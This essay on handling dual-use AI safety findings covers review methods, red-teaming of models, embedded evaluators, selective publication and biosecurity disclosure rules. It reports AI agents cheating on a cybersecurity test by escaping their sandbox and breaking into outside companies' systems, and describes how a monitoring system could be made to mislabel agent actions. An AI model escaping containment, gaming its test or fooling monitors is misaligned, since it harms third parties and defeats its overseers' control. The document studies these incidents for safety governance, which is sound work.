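Biologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer finds eight flaws and the other finds six, with four in common, the estimated total is 12. Together they have found ten different flaws, so about two remain. If only two flaws are in common, the estimate rises to 24, and the reviewers have found 12, or half of them. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Obvious flaws tend to end up on both lists, so the true total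 is usually higher than the estimate.

For each finding, the reviewers record what could go wrong, their evidence, how serious the problem is and how they judged its seriousness. The team answers every finding in writing by a set date, saying what it will change or why it will change nothing.

Without that last rule, criticism is easy to ignore. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 reports on leading AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, but the study could count only public evidence, and outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from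 a failure to act.

### A tabletop exercise for the policy

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary emergency using their real rules. Take the six researchers who found that they could delete half of what a model stores about a document, and suppose they have adopted the model policy. An outside facilitator tells them that the panel has restricted the finding to nine named people, then describes events one at a time. For each event, they have to say who does what, by when, and which clause requires it. A second outsider writes down every question the policy doesn't cover.

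The exercise starts when a journalist emails the project lead a leaked chart from the draft paper and asks whether it is genuine. The policy requires anyone who leaked it by accident to admit it within 24 hours, but it doesn't assign anyone to answer the journalist. If the lead confirms the chart, everyone learns that the method works, and an unusual refusal to comment may suggest the same thing. The laboratory would reveal less by giving a standard reply to all questions about unpublished work. The policy also doesn't list a leak as a trigger for the panel to meet, so the panel meets only if someone thinks to raise a written concern.

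Then the doctoral student accepts a job at a company that sells chatbots, starting in two weeks. The penalties for a deliberate leak are removal from the project and the laboratory's disciplinary process, neither of which matters much to someone who has already left. The lead checks the access list only once a month, so the student could keep access for weeks after leaving. The student also doesn't know what to do if a new colleague suggests the same method, because "I can't discuss that" would be a strong hint. The policy needs a clause that ends access on the last working day, lists what a leaver may say about the work, and names someone to call for advice.

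Finally, a rival rediscovers part of the finding and publishes a method that deletes 30% of the stored text. The basic idea is now public, so hiding it protects nobody, but the team's better version would still make chatbots cheaper to run. The restriction lasts six months, and the policy doesn't require the panel to review it sooner. The student wants credit for finding it first, and the laboratory has a dated record, but the policy doesn't say when anyone may show that record to outsiders.

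The facilitator can make the exercise harder by having all of this happen in one week, and by having one of the outsiders play a director who wants to keep the finding for a product. Under the policy, the director can restrict a result for only 30 days without the arbiter's consent, but trade secrets are excluded as long as the laboratory labels them. The director could label the finding a trade secret and keep it for years. The team might accept this, since the label at least makes the motive clear, but it should know about the loophole before a real director uses it.

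Afterwards, the team amends the policy and repeats the exercise with different events. The exercise can show whether the rules give clear answers, but it is much weaker evidence that people would follow them with their jobs at stake.

### What outside testing of models has found

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early example. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get dangerous biological information out of its model. They began by defining what information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be, since an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information. The experts used a secure version of the model without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public service.

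The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, rarely in most areas but more often in some. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become a real danger within two to three years. This was a judgement, because Anthropic had yet to run its planned comparison with a search engine. The project also led Anthropic to change its training, which reduced the harmful answers, and to add filters to its public model.

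OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, while testing the finished product shows whether the safeguards work. Testers of OpenAI's image generator used substitute descriptions to get past its ban on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI turns such findings into automatic tests so that it can check later models cheaply. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often testers miss something.

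PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in 2025 the two companies tested each other's models, and that both relaxed some of their safeguards to allow it. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting jailbreaks. Rivals have the skills and the motive to find problems in each other's models, but when they test each other at the same time, each also has a reason to soften its criticism.

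Governments can repeat their tests over several years and across companies. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed less than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% about two years later. In cybersecurity, they progressed from apprentice-level tasks to some that usually require ten years of experience.

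The most independent test of 2026 came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO investigators tested the four chatbots that spring without telling the companies. They tried to plan a bombing with two of the chatbots and an attack on the electrical grid with the other two. Every chatbot blocked some attempts, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. Experts they consulted thought the plans were largely viable.

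MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so we can't tell from the test how much the AI added. Still, the test showed that determined people could get past the safeguards of four major products in less than a day.

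### When the test itself is dangerous

A test that finds dangerous abilities also produces dangerous information. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse a model. GAO therefore didn't publish its prompts or methods, or reveal which chatbot had helped with which attack. Anthropic left the details of its biology project out of its public account and briefed governments and other laboratories privately.

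This secrecy makes the results harder to check. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from, and GAO pointed to its description of its methods. Without the prompts, readers can't determine the source themselves. Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a harmless task that needs the same skills. Otherwise, before the first prompt, they need their own handling policy that specifies who will store the answers, who will delete them and what the report may contain.

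In 2026, some models also did damage themselves while being tested. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

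Other companies had this problem too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents at Anthropic in which mistakes in setting up a test gave models access to the internet. The models then broke into the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic did not notice at first. In August the press reported a similar incident at Meta.

A hacking test rewards a model for getting past barriers, so testers should expect it to try the barriers around the test too. They should check that the sandbox is closed before they put a capable model inside it, since its settings may be wrong even if someone believes they are correct. They should also keep the scoring system out of the model's reach. Someone with the authority to stop the test has to watch it as it runs, because a model can do a great deal before anyone reads the logs.

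METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how people could lose control of such systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They questioned staff about how OpenAI had put together the data and asked for a more complete set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A short visit after an incident can establish a lot about what the agents involved in it did, but investigators who depend on the company's selection of data can't rule out that something is missing.

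### Evaluators who work inside the laboratory

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, define this as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that ordinary outside testers often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Testers who can only send questions to a model over the internet also can't check whether its developer would notice an agent misbehaving inside the company.

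METR ran the first trial in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic used to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. Changing one setting could make the system mislabel what agents were doing, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have found this very hard to spot.

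The GovAI paper recommends that embedded evaluators examine at least how a company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts what those agents can do, and how well aligned its models are. They would work continuously, because the company's models and systems keep changing, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency.

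Evaluators with this much access will learn things that could help a competitor or a criminal. The paper suggests company-owned computers, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to pass on secrets than an employee who can move directly to a rival.

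On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture was an awkward choice because it and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

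Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the GovAI proposal. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and legal advice, and that METR can object publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. The evaluators normally don't have access to details of model architecture, because they may also work for other companies.

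OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
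- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's task includes debugging, so it partly serves the company. The task could also improve the models, which makes it a dual-use project itself.

OpenAI offers these organisations source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs, but critics think this falls short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors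 have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

Restrictions on conversations between employees and outsiders matter because employees often know which question an outsider should have asked. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one of the two, Mikita Balesni, who wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said the three had broken its rules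 on sensitive information.

### What a clean report is worth

Reviewers usually depend on the laboratory, and sometimes on a government, for access. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep other new models from the institute until US officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the institute's access depends on voluntary agreements. GAO avoided this problem by using products that anyone could buy, which isn't possible for an unreleased model or a confidential research project.

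Confidentiality can also hide bad results. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, and those at the lowest need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews under such terms, five go badly, and it blocks four of those. The public sees five good reports and one bad one. Announcing every review when it begins would let people ask what happened to the missing four.

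An honest report that finds no flaws still proves little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply in other settings. A limited number of attempts also can't rule out a low rate of failure. If each attempt to break a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate a million such attempts would break the safeguard about 10,000 times. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they can keep trying until they learn what works.

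For a project or a policy, a clean report is worth only as much as the reviewers' chance of spotting a problem. Suppose a team thinks there is a 40% chance that its plan has a serious flaw, and its reviewers would catch such a flaw 30% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw is still

(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 32%

If they would catch it 90% of the time, the same clean report brings the chance down to about 6%. The team can roughly estimate the reviewers' success rate by planting a few mistakes in the documents, telling the reviewers that it has done so, and counting how many they find. If they find only one in four, the team should give them more time or look for better reviewers.

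## Choosing who gets to see a finding

In differential publishing, researchers release a finding first, or only, to people who are likely to use it for safety. The six researchers who found that a chatbot needs only half of what it stores about a document have a panel and a choice of three tiers, but the panel still has to decide who belongs in each tier. "Vetted" could mean four colleagues at another university or the staff of a government institute, and "public" could mean a forum post for specialists or a talk at a large conference.

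### From nobody to everybody

| Audience | What the team gains | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the team | The lowest chance of a leak | Nobody else can check the result or build on it |
| Named individuals | Criticism from people the team trusts | Strangers with the right expertise never see it |
| A vetted group of safety researchers | Several teams can work on it at once | Someone has to do the vetting, and every member can leak |
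| A government institute or industry body | It can warn several companies at once | The team can't control who reads it next |
| A specialist forum | Quick comments, mostly from people who care about safety | Anyone can read it and pass it on |
| A preprint | Academics take notice and can cite it | Many more readers work on capabilities |
| A conference | Peer review, reputation and newcomers to the field | Most of the audience wants to build better systems |

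Marius Hobbhahn (a co-founder of Apollo Research) and Lawrence Chan recommend differential publishing for interpretability research. They would first send work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, so a narrow release can preserve much of that benefit.

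A narrow release loses other benefits of publication. Newcomers can't read documents that circulate only among insiders, and people without a reputation need publications to get jobs and grants. Researchers also tend to explain their work better and check it more carefully when they know strangers will read it.

Hobbhahn and Chan see the most danger in basic insights into how networks work, less in tools that detect something in an existing model, and very little in another example of a known result. The six researchers' finding is about how models store text, so it is a basic insight.

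The audiences in the table are less separate than they appear. An interpretability study by Neel Nanda spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. A team that posts on a specialist forum should therefore assume that anyone may eventually read the post.

Sharing a finding with a government is also risky. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) report one of their expert advisers' warning that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if officials share it only with those who need to know.

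There are few good ways to share a finding beyond a single team without making it public. One commenter thought Hobbhahn and Chan's field published too much, but could suggest little beyond keeping work inside one research group and had no good answer for people who work alone. The commenter did like workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite.

### Releasing part of a finding

A team can also publish some parts of its work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that each part helps different people. Readers gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone," skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. An insight mainly helps strong researchers who had nearly reached it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts can rewrite it from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't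 afford to train a model.

Withholding code therefore does little to keep a finding from speeding up progress in capabilities. If the six researchers published their result without code, a company that sells chatbots could probably write its own version of the program within weeks. Withholding code does more to prevent misuse by amateurs, for example if the finding is a way to remove a model's refusals.

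In February 2019, OpenAI released a small version of its language model GPT-2 but held back the larger ones, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. They showed that skilled people could get round it, but people without those skills still had to wait until somebody else published a copy.

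Another option is to publish a warning without the method. A team that has broken a company's safeguard can say publicly that the safeguard fails and give the prompts that broke it only to the company. This works best when whoever receives the details can fix the problem.

The six researchers would find it harder to separate the two. They could safely warn that chatbots sometimes leave out things they have read. But if they explained how to detect this from the parts of the model that control what it keeps, a reader could work out which parts to delete.

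Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and releasing those first. But a defensive tool can also help an attacker. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When the team discarded the articles the detector flagged, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter their own fakes the same way.

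### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a finding to everyone would produce safety benefits worth *S* and harm worth *H*. A vetted group would produce 60% of the benefits and has a 20% chance of leaking. For simplicity, a leak does as much harm as open release and adds no benefits. The expected values are

- open release: *S* − *H*
- vetted group: 0.6*S* − 0.2*H*
- withholding: 0

Open release is better than sharing with the vetted group when 0.4*S* is greater than 0.8*H*, or when *H* is below 0.5*S*. Sharing with the vetted group is better than withholding when 0.6*S* is greater than 0.2*H*, or when *H* is below 3*S*. If the panel thinks the harm *H* would be about twice the benefit *S*, it should choose the vetted group.

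More generally, if the group produces a share *a* of the benefits and leaks with probability *l*, the two thresholds are *S* × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *l*) and *S* × *a* ÷ *l*. The vetted group is worth using only if *a* is greater than *l*.

| Chance of a leak | Open release is best | Vetted group is best | Withholding is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | *H* below 0.42*S* | 0.42*S* to 12*S* | above 12*S* |
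| 20% | *H* below 0.5*S* | 0.5*S* to 3*S* | above 3*S* |
| 50% | *H* below 0.8*S* | 0.8*S* to 1.2*S* | above 1.2*S* |
| 60% | *H* below *S* | never | above *S* |

The more likely the group is to leak the finding, the more attractive it is to publish it or keep it quiet instead. If the chance of a leak is 60%, the team might as well choose one of those two options.

The effect of rediscovery depends on who rediscovers the finding. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a competitor or criminal will soon find the same thing and use it in secret. Half the expected harm will then happen whatever the team decides, so its decision affects only the other half. Both thresholds therefore double. Open release is best up to *H* = *S*, and sharing with the vetted group is best from there up to *H* = 6*S*.

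If another research team is likely to publish the finding, the public will get its benefits and harms whatever the first team does. The decision then matters less, but the thresholds stay the same. "Someone else will publish it anyway" is therefore a poor reason to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe reject it for a different reason: if every team used this excuse, the whole field would publish everything. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

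*H* has to be an average over all possible outcomes, including unlikely ones. Suppose a finding has a 99% chance of doing harm worth 0.1*S* and a 1% chance of doing harm worth 100*S*. The most likely outcome favours open release, but the average harm is about 1.1*S*, which favours the vetted group. The calculation also leaves out the fact that the team can widen a narrow release later but can never narrow a wide one.

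### When publication helps defenders

For misuse, part of *S* is the help that publication gives defenders. This help is often large in computer security, where a company can usually fix a flaw in its software within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Attackers may well have found the flaw by themselves, too. Researchers therefore usually warn the company first and publish later.

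Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed this reasoning without checking whether it fits AI. Grover's creators, for instance, argued that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed one to study. But people often use AI to exploit social habits, which a software update can't fix. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and a system that checked for fakes might have to listen to everyone's calls.

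Other fields have the same difficulty. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would cause more misuse than it prevents in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny, so they don't conclude that researchers should withhold all such work. They were writing in 2020, mostly about fake text and voices.

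Their reasoning also helps sort alignment findings. A trick that gets past the safeguards of a chatbot on a company's own servers resembles a software flaw, because the company can fix it for everyone at once. A cheap way to remove the refusals from a model that people have already downloaded is more like the master key, because nobody can update all the copies.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 people know about a finding that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each of them could post it online, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

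1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A finding that should stay private will probably get out if enough people can each release it, even if they all mean well and judge correctly 95% of the time. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. The person most optimistic about releasing the finding decides for everyone, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

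In their fuller model, each person's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, four people are enough to make the chance of a mistaken release about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as their historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the design together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

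One of three proposed remedies is for the people involved to share their evidence and try to agree. This takes time, doesn't always produce agreement, and is impossible if they don't know about each other. Telling others about the finding may also be dangerous in itself.

Alternatively, each person can set a higher bar for acting alone by asking what the finding would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly. In one version of the model, where releases are as likely to be good as bad, someone who is the only person able to release a finding should do so if they estimate its value above 0. With two people the bar rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1, which is as large as a typical error in estimating the value. However, a higher bar keeps good findings just below it hidden, and people rarely have the numbers needed to set it.

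The third remedy is to let one person or body decide and to accept the decision even if it seems wrong. The rule for choosing who decides can be quite arbitrary. In a model with five people, letting the tallest decide worked almost as well as the best possible bar. A panel does even better. If three members vote and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if all three tend to believe the same bad arguments, the majority will be wrong almost 5% of the time.

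A panel also binds only people who have agreed to obey it. If 20 laboratories independently make the same discovery, the unilateralist's curse still applies to them as a group, even if each has an excellent panel.

If everyone must consent before a finding is shared, as Conjecture requires before it makes a project public, the most pessimistic person decides for everyone instead of the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse too.

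Some people reject the idea that acting alone is a curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that even Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, concede that history doesn't clearly support more conformity. People who acted against the consensus have often done good. The objection is weaker when an action is irreversible and could do extreme harm, but only a few alignment findings carry that risk.

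### The dispute over openness

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several colleagues how much interpretability research should be public. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, would publish almost all of it. He thought the danger was very small compared with other problems, and suspected that objectors were following a moral rule more than estimating effects.

Nanda broadly agreed. He thinks researchers must get much better at interpretability for alignment to go well, which will take a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities. He accepts that such a field will do some harm. He would still hesitate to publish a result that directly helps capabilities researchers without teaching anyone much about how models work. But he thinks choosing what to study matters far more than choosing what to publish.

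Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, thinks the field has been harmless only because it is still primitive. He believes researchers may need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that is roughly as good as GPT-2 before they can detect deception reliably. He expects anyone with that understanding to be able to build far more capable systems, since developers found today's designs mostly by guesswork. He therefore wants laboratories to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements now, before they need them.

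Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes a similar view. He guessed that the field was not yet close to a dangerous insight and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. However, he expects successful interpretability research to produce serious advances in capabilities before it makes AI safe, so he thinks it will have to become private at some point. He would like a network of researchers from different organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He thinks it is much more urgent to stop publishing capabilities research.

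Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, wants people to stop publishing now. She argues that nearly any idea about AI helps capabilities more than alignment, because many more people work on capabilities and a powerful system is easier to build than a safe one. She rejects the arguments that an idea's effect is too small to matter or that an idea is harmless because it is already public, since drawing more attention to it can still do damage. She admits that nobody has built a good way to share research privately, and advises people to keep their ideas to themselves. If alignment researchers followed this advice, most of them could no longer build on each other's work. Leake accepts that this would make their job harder but still thinks it would be better than the present situation.

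Beren Millidge (2023) makes the strongest case against secrecy in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*. He supported secrecy until he saw it in practice. People often told him they had a dangerous idea, but when he finally heard it, it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. They hadn't checked because a long literature search seemed pointless for an idea they didn't plan to pursue, and nobody else could correct them while they kept it secret.

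Millidge thinks secrecy also distorts people's behaviour. A researcher who claims to have a dangerous idea seems clever and responsible, and loses nothing if the idea is worthless. Access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and managers can avoid questions by saying their reasons are too dangerous to share. He based these claims on personal experience and didn't measure how common such behaviour is.

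He would allow secrecy only when there is strong evidence that an idea meets four conditions:

1. It advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. The field doesn't already know it.
4. It has no value for safety.

The first three are sensible questions for a panel, though answering the second may require dangerous work. The fourth goes too far. Every dual-use finding has some value for safety, so the rule would require researchers to publish all of them, even one that made training a hundred times cheaper. Millidge himself says that people generally shouldn't share a discovery like that.

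These disagreements are partly about the numbers in the worked example. Ngo and Nanda think *H* is small compared with *S* for nearly all current work. Leake thinks *H* is almost always larger than *S*, and Bushnaq and Soares expect *H* to grow as the field succeeds.

Millidge also doubts that a vetted group would produce close to 60% of the benefits. He argues that scientific progress comes from large numbers of people, including outsiders whom no trusted group would have thought to invite, such as Einstein when he worked in a patent office. If the group produced only 20% of the benefits and still had a 20% chance of leaking, sharing a finding with it would never be the best option.

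One commenter replied that a few people often find a field's central idea, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, and that many others then apply it. If so, small groups would be more productive but also more dangerous, because everyone else could build on a single leaked idea.

### Rules from biology

Biologists have argued about dangerous findings for decades, and they now have more detailed procedures for handling them than alignment researchers do. Atanda and colleagues developed one of these procedures for a biosecurity centre at RAND, an American research organisation. It covers information rather than laboratory materials, which makes it easier to adapt to alignment.

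The lead researcher submits a ten-question form with the project proposal, which usually takes less than half an hour to fill in. If the project goes ahead, a second form, with 16 questions, is due within eight weeks and no later than the project's midpoint. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication, in case it has found something unexpected.

The team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five grid turns the two scores into one of four recommendations:

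- Carry on and publish.
- Carry on, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as the methods or datasets.
- Carry on, but share the results only with people who need them.
- Do not do the research.

A study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would fall into the second group. The centre's leaders make the final decision and can consult outside experts.

Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid works badly for unlikely disasters, because it may put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. If a disaster would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at a 0.01% chance and 10,000 at a 1% chance. They recommend calculating such cases directly. They tried the procedure on imaginary cases and real RAND projects, but they don't report whether it led to better decisions.

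A second proposal would restrict data before anyone uses it to train AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and 10 colleagues, *Science*, 2026) calls on governments and funders to limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data. According to its abstract, the paper builds on an earlier, more general appeal that more than 100 researchers had endorsed. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports instead that they endorsed the framework itself.

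A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five levels. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 4 would include data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous. The rules would apply only to new data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

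For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system and receive only results that someone had checked. The data would never leave the system. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

Some evidence suggests that restricting data would work. Two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of the training. Researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and it improved at predicting sequences it hadn't seen. Leaving out dangerous data therefore achieves little if other people can download the data and train the model on it.

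The levels also depend on an untested assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest danger from data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour, but they note that some models use only a virus's genetic sequence to predict how well it will spread. If such models become good enough, the levels will have to change.

Other biosecurity researchers would restrict the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI, an American nonprofit, to base access to each biological AI tool on the tool's risk.

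The comparison with alignment fails in several ways. One is that a secure computer can't stop people from repeating an idea they remember. The six researchers could explain their discovery in two sentences, and anyone who heard them would remember it. Secure systems work much better for other products of alignment research, such as collections of jailbreaks, unfinished models or the training data for a model built to deceive.

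Biologists also worry mainly about terrorists and hostile governments, whereas alignment researchers may worry about respectable companies doing legal work. Vetting can exclude someone with a criminal record, but it is much less effective against an engineer who wants safe AI and works for a company that is trying to make cheaper chatbots.

Physical obstacles also give biologists more time than alignment researchers have, since a software company can test a published training method the afternoon it comes out. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda used articles from scientific journals to start an anthrax programme and built a crude laboratory, but never carried out the large-scale release it had planned.

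Restrictions can shut people out in either field. Newsmax quotes the *Science* article's call for governments to make sure researchers from poorer institutions and countries can still take part. An alignment group that admits only people its members already know would have the same problem.

### What laboratories keep to themselves

The largest AI companies already withhold some of their safety research, but nobody has measured how much. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, collects accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said most of its research on existential risk was published. Both could be right, because French-Owen had seen more work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm.

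Other former OpenAI employees described pressure. Steven Adler said he met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. A policy researcher said approval had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI and had to persuade several colleagues first. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer system. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said that teams weighed the usefulness of a paper against the work of writing it. These are only a few accounts, and people who had a bad experience may be more willing to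 talk.

The post suggests that ordinary reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. Papers take a long time to write, and many improvements seem too small to justify one. But some findings are dual-use. A commenter cited scalable oversight, which tries to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. The commenter thought it made up a large share of the laboratories' safety research and was useful enough for capabilities that the laboratories wouldn't want to publish it by default.

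Companies may also have selfish reasons to withhold safety findings. Corporate customers will pay for reliability, so a laboratory could profit from being the only one with a safe product. It might also hide a safety method it considers too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using it. The post offers no direct evidence that AI companies do either, but it cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who found that makers of self-driving cars kept crash data from each other partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

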